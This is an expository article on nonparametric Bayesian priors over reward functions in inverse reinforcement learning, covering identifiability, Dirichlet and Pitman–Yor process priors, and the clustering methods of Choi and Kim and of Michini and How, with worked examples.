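# Nonparametric Bayesian priors over reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning, and what they assume

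## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why the prior matters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In IRL, the behaviour is known and the goal is to infer the reward function, which gives a number to each state or action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and it has two main uses. One is to learn about the reward itself, as an economist studying preferences might. The other is apprenticeship learning, in which a machine watches an expert, infers the expert's reward function, and then has to act well on its own, possibly in states the expert never visited.

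Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Bayesian IRL therefore spreads probability over all of them, starting from a prior, which is a distribution over reward functions chosen before observing any behaviour. Dirichlet, Pitman–Yor and Gaussian process priors appeal to researchers because they seem to assume very little about what people might want. Whether they do matters more in IRL than in most of statistics, because some questions about a person's reward can't be settled by any amount of recorded behaviour, and the prior determines the answers to those.

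### A walk to work

Suppose someone walks to work every morning, either through a park or along a busy high street, and both routes take equally long. The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (home, park, high street, office), a set of actions (which way to turn), transition probabilities for where each action leads, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function R. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the reward at s plus the discounted reward from then on, assuming the best choices afterwards.

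Let γ be 0.9, and let the office end the process with a reward of zero. Then

Q(home, park) − Q(home, street) = 0.9 × (R(park) − R(street)).

An observer doing IRL knows everything here except R. Suppose the observer has watched the walker on ten mornings, and the walker walked through the park on eight of them.

### The Bayesian version

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave the problem its Bayesian form. They assumed that the person is trying to maximise total reward (and is not, say, exploring), and that the person's policy does not change over time. Given R, each observed choice is then independent of the others. For the probability of a single choice they used what the literature now calls the Boltzmann-rational model:

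P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′ open in s.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they choose the best action almost every time. (Ramachandran and Amir call this number α, but here α is reserved for the Dirichlet process.) If β is 1 and the park is worth one unit more than the street, the walker takes the park with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.9), or about 0.71.

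Bayes' theorem does the rest. For a record D of state–action pairs,

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R).

Ramachandran and Amir proposed several choices for the prior P(R), most of which treat the reward of each state as an independent draw. They suggested a flat prior between −Rmax and Rmax for anyone "completely agnostic". They recommended a Gaussian or Laplace prior for problems where most states have negligible reward, and a Beta prior, with its mass at the two ends, for planning problems with a few valuable goals. For adventure games, they dropped independence and used the Ising model from physics, because neighbouring game states tend to have related rewards.

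An IRL algorithm can assume a prior even if it isn't described in Bayesian terms. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's original algorithm (2000) returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015), Choi and Kim later showed that most non-Bayesian IRL algorithms of the time can be interpreted similarly, each with its own prior and measure of fit. The set-up has hardly changed since. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from a prior over reward functions and a model linking the expert's policy to the reward, and focuses on computing the posterior faster.

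### The feasible set

The feasible set contains all the reward functions that explain the observed behaviour equally well. Its contents depend on how the expert is assumed to behave. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, define separate feasible sets for optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show exactly which changes to a reward function leave each kind of behaviour the same.

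The most familiar ambiguity is scale. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, so we can't infer the scale from an expert who always acts optimally. We can infer it if the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, because larger rewards make the expert's choices more consistent. If β is also unknown, behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward scale.

A constant added to every reward also changes nothing, at least in a process that runs for ever or where all routes take equally long. (Where a person can choose when to stop, a positive constant pays them to dawdle.) Constant shifts belong to a larger family, potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function Φ of the state, with Φ = 0 at terminal states, and set

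R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. The value of every action available in s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), and the choice probabilities do not change. Adding a constant c to the reward in a process that never ends is the special case Φ = −c/(1 − γ).

The walker may have chosen as they did on the eight mornings because they like the park, with R(park) = 1 and R(street) = 0. They could also be indifferent to the park and dislike the traffic, with R(park) = 0 and R(street) = −1. These two reward functions differ by a potential that is 1 on both routes, 0.9 at home and 0 at the office. They therefore predict the same walks every morning, even though they describe different preferences.

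The fourth source is places where the person does not go. Skalse and colleagues proved that walks sampled from a Boltzmann-rational expert leave the reward of unreachable transitions completely free. With an optimal expert the gap is wider, since the expert may skip states that were within reach. Rewards there can vary a great deal, though not so much that a detour would have paid. (One more freedom appears when rewards depend on the next state: reward can move between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same.)

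Data from more people can shrink the feasible set, which is the set of reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour, but only so far. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only that each demonstrator comes within a stated distance of optimal. They prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set, and that it shrinks when a new demonstrator performs well enough and covers enough that the earlier ones did not. The set still contains the constant reward function, under which all behaviour is equally good.

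This ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to compute a good policy for the environment in which the expert acted. Any reward that matches a Boltzmann-rational expert will then do, because potential shaping preserves optimal policies. The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. For rewards that may depend on the next state, Skalse and colleagues proved that some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and yet has any chosen expected rewards in the new environment, wherever its transitions differ from the old ones. People usually learn a reward, instead of copying the behaviour, in order to use it in a new environment, so I would not assume that the harmless case is the common one.

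### Prior odds that never move

Write Bayes' theorem for two reward functions and divide one by the other. The term P(D) cancels:

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If the two rewards give every possible record D the same likelihood, the first bracket always equals 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds no matter how many mornings we observe.

Suppose there is a third candidate, a walker who likes the street, and the three candidates have prior probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. Eight park mornings against two favour either of the park-preferring rewards over the street-preferring one by a factor of e^(0.9 × 6), about 221.

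| Candidate | R(park) | R(street) | Prior | After 10 mornings | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the park | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.745 | 0.75 |
| Dislikes the traffic | 0 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.248 | 0.25 |
| Likes the street | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.007 | 0 |

The observer first favoured the wrong candidate but dropped it within two weeks. The odds between the other two were 3 to 1 at both the start and the end.

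Suppose a canal path of the same length now opens, and its reward is known to be 0.5. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss. With unlimited data, the park's mean reward is 0.75, so an assistant that minimises expected loss sends the walker through the park. Had the prior given 0.10 to liking the park and 0.30 to disliking the traffic, the same unlimited data would give a mean of 0.25, and the assistant would choose the canal.

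We can learn more about the walker's reward by watching what they do once the canal path is open. Someone who likes the park takes the canal with probability 0.31 and someone who dislikes the traffic with probability 0.53, so each morning the walker takes the canal multiplies the 3-to-1 odds by about 0.59. The odds stay the same only while the data come from the same source, and Skalse and colleagues recommend observing behaviour in several environments. But an apprentice often has to act before anyone has watched the expert in the new place, and no one can watch the expert everywhere.

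The same thing happens when the prior covers a continuum of rewards. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) gives the general form: conditional on whatever the data can identify, the prior and the posterior are the same distribution. Suppose the observer has learned that R(park) − R(street) is exactly 1, and wants to know how likely it is that the walker finds the park unpleasant (R(park) below zero) and the street even worse. This is impossible under a flat prior on [−1, 1] for each reward, 24% likely under independent standard normal priors, and 25% likely under independent Laplace priors of unit scale. Before any data, all three priors gave a probability of one half that R(park) was below zero.

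The probabilities moved, by different amounts, even though the only information the data contain about the question is the difference between the two routes. Florens and Simoni point out that this is normal when the prior ties the identifiable and unidentifiable parts together. A posterior far from its prior is therefore poor evidence that the data settled the question.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters when a model is not identified. Florens and Simoni cite Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that a lack of identification causes no real difficulty for a Bayesian, since a proper prior always yields a proper posterior. The mathematical claim is correct, but economists who work with such models tend to be warier. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, notes that the answers can be highly sensitive to the prior and studies decisions made with a set of priors instead. The blog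 post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation can separate the two theories, and a physicist can use either for prediction. Observation also cannot separate two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour, but a machine built to maximise one may act very differently from a machine built to maximise the other.

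### What belongs to the behaviour model

The inferred reward depends on the behaviour model as well as the prior. The behaviour model determines which rewards explain the observed choices equally well, and the prior divides the probability among them. Eight mornings out of ten correspond to log-odds of 1.39. The best-fitting gap between park and street is 1.54 with β = 1 and 0.77 with β = 2. If β were −1, so that the walker reliably picked the worse option, the gap would be −1.54 and the walker would prefer the street. A more flexible prior over R does not help choose among these explanations.

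Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), turned this into a general result. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and so captures all the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that fits. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs π for every reward always fits. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

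The natural hope is that the silly pairs are complicated and that a preference for simple explanations would remove them. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and found that the hope fails. Three silly pairs are about as short as any that fit:

- a planner that ignores its input, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that greedily takes the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does;
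- a planner that greedily takes the smallest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Some pairs of a planner and a reward that fit a policy π take little more to describe than π itself. No pair that fits can be much simpler, because running its planner on its reward produces π. Worse, the pair (p, R) that we would call correct has a counterpart with the reward −R and a planner that flips the sign back. The counterpart's description is only a couple of minus signs longer, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

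The argument has weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, so Mindermann and Armstrong have to assume a "reasonable" one. They also conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the silly ones, and support this with evidence of how variable human judgements of rationality are. The objection based on the sign-flipped pair does not depend on that conjecture, and it seems to me the more damaging part of the argument. Watching the person in more environments helped with the canal path, but it does not necessarily help here. The remaining option is to add what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, which no observation of behaviour can supply. Bayesian IRL always makes one sensible assumption of this kind by setting β above zero.

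Later researchers mostly accept the result and look for ways to infer rewards despite it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on behaviour paired with known rewards, so the model learns how the two are related without anyone having to specify a planner. The method needs a source of known rewards, and it needs people to behave in deployment as they did in the training set. The paper also cites Hong and colleagues (2023), who showed that with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the behaviour model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward parameters.

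### What "nonparametric" means

*Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits* (2025) explains that the unknown in a parametric model is a fixed list of numbers, while in a nonparametric model it lies in an infinite-dimensional space. A nonparametric prior therefore has many parameters, and its unknown may be a whole function or probability distribution. Ramachandran and Amir's model is parametric because a reward function on N states is just N numbers.

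"Nonparametric prior over rewards" can mean two quite different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

A Gaussian process is a prior over one unknown function. For the walker, that function is the reward R, which depends on features of a place such as its greenery and noise, and each draw from the prior is a complete reward function. The rewards at any finite set of places follow a multivariate normal distribution, so on four states a Gaussian process is Ramachandran and Amir's Gaussian prior with correlations added. It also gives a consistent rule for extending that distribution to places not yet listed.

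The Dirichlet process and its generalisation, the Pitman–Yor process, are priors over probability distributions. In IRL, a draw from either describes what share of a population has each reward function. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) gives a simple example. The model draws a distribution G from a Dirichlet process, draws a weight vector wᵢ from G for each observed trajectory, and then generates the trajectory from a Boltzmann-rational expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = φ(s)·wᵢ. The model is nonparametric only in G, which is infinite-dimensional. Each individual's reward is still parametric, with a handful of weights.

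Observed behaviour also can't change the odds between two distributions of rewards across a population if both predict the same behaviour. A town where 40% of people like the park and a town where the same 40% dislike the traffic produce the same pattern of walks, so the odds between them depend only on the prior over G, just as the odds between two such rewards for a single walker depended only on the observer's prior.

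Any such prior involves three kinds of commitment. The first is its support, the set of objects for which every neighbourhood has positive prior probability. Under the flat prior above, an unpleasant park was impossible once the gap was known to be 1. In the Dirichlet model, the inferred reward will always be a weighted sum of the chosen features, however many trajectories are observed.

A prior's centre determines what it predicts where there is no data. A Gaussian process is centred on a mean function, often zero, and a Dirichlet process on its base measure G₀, which is the average of the distributions the process might produce. The 2026 model sets G₀ to a standard normal distribution, so before any data, a new person is equally likely to like or dislike each feature, regardless of how they feel about the others.

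Concentration is how tightly the prior clusters around that centre, and so how much data it takes to move belief away from it. In the Dirichlet process, a single number, α, controls concentration. *Incorporating functional summary information in Bayesian neural networks* (2022) describes α as an inverse variance, with a large value forcing G close to G₀. In a Gaussian process, concentration depends on both a variance and a length scale, which is the distance in feature space over which rewards tend to stay similar under the prior. With a long length scale, observing a few walks through one park shifts belief about the reward of every leafy street in town.

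## Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor processes as priors over a population's rewards

Suppose the observer now has walking records from many people in the town but doesn't know who shares whose tastes. Ten mornings of records give little information about any one walker, so inferring each reward separately wastes data. Fitting a single reward to everybody is worse if some people like the park and others avoid it. The compromise is to put a Dirichlet or Pitman–Yor process prior on G, the distribution of rewards across the town, and learn G together with the individual rewards.

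### The Dirichlet process

G gives every set of reward functions a share of the population. Divide all possible reward functions into finitely many parts A₁, …, Aᵣ that don't overlap, such as those that rank the park above the street and those that don't. G follows a Dirichlet process with base measure G₀ and concentration parameter α if, for every such division,

(G(A₁), …, G(Aᵣ)) ~ Dirichlet(αG₀(A₁), …, αG₀(Aᵣ)).

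The Dirichlet distribution on the right is a standard distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. With only two parts, it reduces to a beta distribution for the share G(A), with parameters αG₀(A) and α(1 − G₀(A)). The textbook formulas for the beta distribution then give

E[G(A)] = G₀(A) and Var[G(A)] = G₀(A)(1 − G₀(A))/(α + 1).

Let G₀ be a standard normal distribution for the reward gap between park and street. On average, half the town then prefers the park, whatever the value of α. The standard deviation of that share is 0.15 when α = 10 and 0.35 when α = 1, where the share's beta distribution concentrates near 0 and 1. The probability that more than nine-tenths of the town agree about the park, in either direction, is 41% when α = 1 and 0.2% when α = 10. A small α lets data move G easily, but it also builds in an expectation that the town is lopsided.

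If the observer could see the rewards of n people directly, updating G would be simple. Teh shows in *Dirichlet Process* that the posterior over G is another Dirichlet process, with concentration α + n. Its base measure is a weighted average of G₀, with weight α/(α + n), and point masses at the observed rewards, each with weight 1/(α + n). The prior therefore has as much weight as α observed people. In IRL the observer sees only behaviour, and so has to infer the rewards and update G at the same time.

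### Breaking a stick

The definition by partitions fixes the probabilities but gives no recipe for producing a G. Stick-breaking does. Start with a stick of length 1 and repeat the following for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

- draw a fraction Vₖ from Beta(1, α) and break that fraction off the stick that remains;
- call the length of the broken piece πₖ, so that πₖ = Vₖ(1 − V₁)…(1 − Vₖ₋₁);
- draw a reward function Rₖ from G₀ and give it the share πₖ of the population.

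The result is G = Σ πₖδ(Rₖ), where δ(Rₖ) puts all its probability on the reward function Rₖ. Each Rₖ is a component of the population. Each break takes, on average, 1/(1 + α) of what is left, so the expected shares of the first three components are 50%, 25% and 12.5% when α = 1, and about 9%, 8% and 7.5% when α = 10.

G is therefore always discrete, even when G₀ is smooth. Two people whose rewards are drawn independently from G have exactly the same reward function with probability 1/(1 + α), whereas under a normal G₀ this probability would be zero. Teh notes that when α is very large, G assigns any fixed set of rewards nearly the same probability as G₀ does, but G is still discrete.

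This is a substantive assumption about people, that the town divides into types and everyone of a given type has exactly the same reward function. Clustering methods depend on these exact ties, because there would be no clusters to find without them.

### The Chinese restaurant process

A learner rarely needs G itself. Averaging over G leaves a rule for adding people one at a time, which Lester Dubins and Jim Pitman named the Chinese restaurant process in the early 1980s. People are customers and clusters are tables. The first customer takes a new table. Once n customers have sat down, with nₖ of them at table k, the next customer

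- joins table k with probability nₖ/(α + n);
- starts a new table with probability α/(α + n), and that table gets a reward function drawn from G₀.

Large tables attract more customers, so an early lead tends to grow, but the order of arrival does not affect the probability of a final seating plan. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite sequence with this property behaves like independent draws from some random distribution. That distribution is here the Dirichlet process, so the restaurant rule, the stick-breaking construction and the partitions all describe the same prior.

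### What the discount parameter changes

The Pitman–Yor process has a discount parameter d, with 0 ≤ d < 1, and d = 0 gives the Dirichlet process. Franssen and van der Vaart (2021), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type*, call stick-breaking the easiest way to define it (they write σ for d and M for α). The fraction Vₖ comes from Beta(1 − d, α + kd), so when d > 0 its average falls with every break. Compared with a Dirichlet process with the same α, the first few kinds of people then take up less of the stick, and a long tail of rare kinds takes up more.

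When n customers are seated at K tables, the next customer joins table k, which has nₖ customers, with probability (nₖ − d)/(α + n) and starts a new table with probability (α + dK)/(α + n). The discount d is subtracted from the weight of each existing table, and the total, dK, is added to the weight of a new one. This removes a large share of the weight of a table with one customer but very little from a table with a hundred, so small clusters grow more slowly and new ones appear more often.

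The partition definition does not survive. When d is above zero, the shares of a finite division no longer follow a Dirichlet distribution in general. Their mean and variance are still easy to find from the restaurant rule. Let p be the probability that two people share a table. Both of them fall in A with probability pG₀(A) + (1 − p)G₀(A)², and subtracting G₀(A)² leaves a variance of pG₀(A)(1 − G₀(A)). The second customer joins the first with probability p = (1 − d)/(1 + α), so

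E[G(A)] = G₀(A) and Var[G(A)] = G₀(A)(1 − G₀(A))(1 − d)/(α + 1).

Raising d therefore pulls the shares of broad groups towards their values under G₀, as raising α does. Unlike α, it also changes how fast the number of clusters grows with the sample size.

### Six trajectories by hand

Six people enter the restaurant, each with one recorded trajectory. The table below follows them under a Dirichlet process with α = 1 and a Pitman–Yor process with α = 1 and d = 0.25, using the same random numbers for both. In each row, the options' probabilities are laid end to end from 0 to 1, and the person takes the option where the random number falls.

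| Trajectory | Random number | Dirichlet options | Dirichlet result | Pitman–Yor options | Pitman–Yor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none needed | new 1 | starts A | new 1 | starts A |
| 2 | 0.31 | A 0.50, new 0.50 | joins A | A 0.38, new 0.63 | joins A |
| 3 | 0.62 | A 0.67, new 0.33 | joins A | A 0.58, new 0.42 | starts B |
| 4 | 0.81 | A 0.75, new 0.25 | starts B | A 0.44, B 0.19, new 0.38 | starts C |
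| 5 | 0.44 | A 0.60, B 0.20, new 0.20 | joins A | A 0.35, B 0.15, C 0.15, new 0.35 | joins B |
| 6 | 0.72 | A 0.67, B 0.17, new 0.17 | joins B | A 0.29, B 0.29, C 0.13, new 0.29 | starts D |

The Dirichlet run ends with two clusters, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {4, 6}. The Pitman–Yor run ends with four: {1, 2}, {3, 5}, {4} and {6}. The difference is smaller on average. Over many repetitions, the mean number of clusters is 2.45 for the Dirichlet process and 3.08 for the Pitman–Yor process.

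The probability of the Dirichlet seating plan does not depend on the order in which the trajectories arrive. In the original order, it is 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 × 1/6, which is 1/120. If trajectories 4 and 6 had arrived first and the other four afterwards, it would be 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6, which is also 1/120.

The calculation so far has not used any behaviour. To generate it, we draw a reward for each cluster from G₀. For example, the park might be worth one unit more than the street for A and one unit less for B. Each person then walks to work as a Boltzmann-rational agent with their cluster's reward. Inference works backwards from the walks to the clusters and rewards.

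### Choi and Kim's model

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) added this prior to Bayesian IRL in a method called DPM-BIRL, for Dirichlet process mixture. Choi and Kim assumed that each trajectory comes from someone with one fixed reward function, and that nobody knows how many reward functions there are or which trajectories share one.

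The model's rewards are weighted sums of known features, with weight vector r. Under the base measure G₀, the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². Choi and Kim also tried a uniform G₀. The restaurant process assigns the M trajectories to clusters, and each cluster gets a weight vector drawn from G₀. Each trajectory then follows the Boltzmann-rational model with its cluster's weights.

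No formula gives the posterior, so Choi and Kim sample from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a change to its current answer and accepts or rejects the change at random. The acceptance probabilities are set so that, in the long run, it visits each answer in proportion to that answer's posterior probability. Each round of DPM-BIRL has two parts.

The first part reconsiders each trajectory's cluster. The algorithm takes the trajectory out and proposes a cluster by the restaurant rule, as though that person had arrived last. If the proposal is a new cluster, it draws a fresh reward from G₀. It then accepts the proposal with probability

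min{1, P(trajectory | proposed reward) / P(trajectory | current reward)}.

Suppose the sixth walker in the Dirichlet run took the park on four mornings out of ten, and that four of the other people are in A and one is in B. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1 as before, B's reward fits that record better than A's by a factor of e^(0.9 × 2), or 6.05. The restaurant rule favours A by 4 to 1. If we ignore the chance of a new cluster, the walker belongs to B with probability 6.05/(6.05 + 4), about 60%. The sampler reaches this probability because it proposes A four times as often as B, but accepts every move from A to B and only about one in six moves back. A record with five park mornings would fit both rewards equally well, and the walker would belong to A with probability 80% because A is bigger.

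In the second part, the algorithm updates the reward of each cluster, using every trajectory assigned to it. This is where people of the same kind benefit from one another's data. Let f(r) be the likelihood of those trajectories multiplied by the density of r under G₀. The proposal is

r* = r + (τ²/2)∇log f(r) + τε,

where ε is standard normal noise and τ sets the step size. The gradient term pushes the proposal towards rewards that explain the cluster better, and the noise keeps the sampler exploring. The algorithm accepts r* with probability

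min{1, f(r*)g(r*, r) / (f(r)g(r, r*))},

where g(x, y) is the density of proposing y from x. The g terms compensate for the gradient, which makes some moves easier to propose than their reverses. Choi and Kim chose this method because it reaches regions of high probability faster than blind steps do.

After the sampler has run, the model has a prior for the next person's reward:

P(r | clusters) = α/(α + M) × G₀(r) + Σ nₖ/(α + M) × δ(r − rₖ).

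After the six walkers, a seventh has A's reward with probability 4/7, B's with probability 2/7 and a new one from G₀ with probability 1/7. The seventh walker's trajectory then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. To save time, Choi and Kim don't sample again for the new person. They replace the G₀ term with a single reward r̂, the most probable one given the new trajectory alone, and take a weighted average of r̂ and the cluster rewards. This shortcut tends to overstate the probability that the person has a new reward, because it uses the fit of r̂ where a full calculation would average the fit over all of G₀.

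### Clustering with a fixed number of intentions

The main alternative at the time was expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with missing labels. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) applied it to IRL in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. They had in mind uses such as surveillance, where a system might infer people's intentions at a train station to classify their behaviour.

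Their algorithm starts with K random reward functions and alternates between an E-step and an M-step. The E-step computes the probability that each trajectory belongs to each cluster, which is proportional to the cluster's current share times the likelihood of the trajectory under the cluster's reward. The M-step sets each cluster's share to its average membership probability across trajectories and refits its reward by maximum likelihood, weighting each trajectory by its probability of membership. A trajectory can belong partly to several clusters. The algorithm has no prior over rewards and no penalty for using another cluster.

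The user must choose K, which acts as an upper limit. In one experiment, two experts crossed a 5 × 5 grid with puddles, one avoiding the puddles and the other ignoring them. With 12 trajectories and K = 5, the algorithm separated the experts correctly. Three of the five policies it returned were duplicates, however, and Babeş-Vroman and colleagues identified the experts by hand. In a driving simulator, a person imitated four driving styles. An apprentice served a new driver better when it used EM with K = 6 than when it learned from that driver's record alone or treated all the data as one expert's.

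For a new person, EM averages the existing rewards, weighted by how well each explains the new trajectory, so someone with an unfamiliar reward is still assigned a blend of familiar ones. The Dirichlet process instead assigns a probability of α/(α + M) to a reward nobody has yet shown. This difference seems more important than not having to choose K, since the user still has to choose α.

### How well DPM-BIRL worked

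Choi and Kim compared DPM-BIRL with this EM method and with ordinary Bayesian IRL run separately on each trajectory. Their main measure was how much value, under a person's true reward, a learner loses by acting optimally for the inferred reward instead of the true one.

The gridworld was 8 × 8, and one move in five failed and sent the agent in a random direction. Each 2 × 2 block had its own feature, giving 16 weights, and each of three agents had a random reward with about four-fifths of the weights set to zero. Choi and Kim varied the number of 40-step trajectories per agent from 2 to 12 and averaged over 10 random problems. With few trajectories, neither DPM-BIRL nor EM clustered the agents well, and both lost about as much value as separate inference. With more, both did better than separate inference, and DPM-BIRL lost significantly less value than EM with K = 3, 6 or 9. DPM-BIRL also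 converged much faster, because EM solves several complete IRL problems in every iteration.

In the highway problem, a car drove on a three-lane road among slower traffic. Six yes-or-no features recorded collisions, the car's lane and its speed. One simulated driver preferred to drive fast in the left lane and another to drive fast in the right lane, both without collisions. The third preferred to drive slowly and collide with other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. The learner also had to infer the reward behind new trajectories from a driver chosen at random from the three. Results are averaged over 10 data sets and reported with standard errors.

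| Method | Value lost | Clusters found | Value lost, new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian IRL | 0.52 ± 0.05 | none | 0.41 ± 0.00 |
| EM, K = 3 | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 2.20 ± 0.20 | 4.14 ± 0.88 |
| EM, K = 6 | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 3.10 ± 0.18 | 0.82 ± 0.53 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform G₀ | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 3.30 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.04 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal G₀ | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 3.10 ± 0.10 | 0.30 ± 0.04 |

Sharing data within clusters cut the loss by about a third compared with separate inference. The comparison with EM is harder to interpret, because the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the Dirichlet prior from that of better search. EM did worst when given the correct number of drivers, which Choi and Kim attribute to it getting stuck in poor local solutions, and with K = 6 it also found about the right number of clusters. Much of DPM-BIRL's advantage over EM may therefore come from better search.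 Finding about three clusters is also less impressive because a Dirichlet process prior with α = 1 already averages 2.8 clusters for nine trajectories, before any data are used.

Choi and Kim got nearly identical results with the uniform and normal base measures, but they measured the loss on the same road where the drivers had driven. In an unchanged environment, reward functions that can't be distinguished from behaviour alone are all equally good, so this test could not detect the harm that a poor choice of G₀ would do on a different road.

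Their last experiment used the video game *Mario Bros.*, with three trajectories from each of four players: an expert, a coin collector, an enemy killer and a player who avoided both coins and enemies. Choi and Kim had a simulator of the game but not a complete model, so they used relative entropy IRL, which does not need a model. EM did not recover the four players even after 100 restarts. DPM-BIRL found five clusters and, by Choi and Kim's count, made one mistake, putting one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's.

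The fifth cluster came from splitting the enemy-killer cluster in two. Both halves gave killing an enemy a weight of 1.00, but they gave collecting a coin weights of −1.00 and −0.42. When Choi and Kim simulated players with each reward on 20 random levels, the players collected almost the same number of coins, 7.55 and 7.85 on average, and killed 2.8 and 1.9 enemies. These look more like one player on different occasions than two kinds of player. A discrete G cannot represent rewards as similar but not identical. It must either give two trajectories exactly the same reward or treat their rewards as independent draws from G₀. An earlier model by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) allows for similar rewards by giving every trajectory its own reward under a common prior, but it forms no groups.

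### Later mixtures of the two approaches

Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, combined the two methods. An inner EM loop lets trajectories belong partly to several clusters, and an outer loop can create new clusters. They resample the clusters to avoid wasting computation on unlikely ones. They suggest that a cluster may sometimes indicate a missing feature. If some walkers avoid the park only when it rains, a model without weather may split one kind of person into two clusters.

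Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, objected to Choi and Kim's likelihood because it multiplies the probabilities of individual actions, which makes a trajectory's probability depend partly on how many choice points it passes through. Their method is based on maximum entropy IRL, which assigns probabilities to entire trajectories. They tested it on a simulated robot sorting onions in two ways they had seen workers use: rolling the onions to look for blemishes, which is fast but inaccurate, and picking them up one at a time. They describe the method as combining maximum entropy IRL with Dirichlet process clustering, but neither α nor a base measure appears in the final optimisation problem. A term that favours uneven cluster sizes, rather than a Dirichlet process prior, keeps the number of clusters down.

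The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets a person change reward functions in the middle of a trajectory, but it still draws them from a fixed, finite set of K and fits them by EM. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most methods for multiple intentions handle only discrete states and don't extend to large continuous state spaces, whether or not they fix K.

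### Subgoals within one demonstration

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, also 2012) treats single steps of a demonstration as the customers in the restaurant, rather than people or whole trajectories. Michini and How reasoned that one complicated reward function is hard to search for, and that a sequence of simple ones may explain the same behaviour. Each table has a subgoal g, and its reward is a positive constant at state g and zero everywhere else.

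For each observed state and action, the model uses the restaurant rule to pick an existing subgoal or a new one. It then generates the action as a Boltzmann-rational step toward that subgoal. Inference alternately resamples each step's subgoal and each subgoal's location. Michini and How allow subgoals only at states the demonstrator visited, which assumes that the demonstrator reached every subgoal. This restriction also saves time, because the algorithm can solve the planning problem once for each visited state and reuse the solutions.

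They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with walls. When the demonstrator headed for three subgoals in turn, the mismatch with the observed actions reached its minimum after about 40 iterations, and the inferred locations converged to the true ones. When the data came from a single reward built from six distance features, the method matched the demonstrator as well as three standard IRL algorithms did. In the most informative test, the demonstrator visited three places and returned to the start. The standard algorithms never converged, because no reward that depends only on the current state explains leaving a place and then coming back to it. The subgoal method found all four subgoals. Every experiment counted the observed actions that the learned policy got wrong, which shows how well the method explains a demonstration but not how well it predicts a new one.

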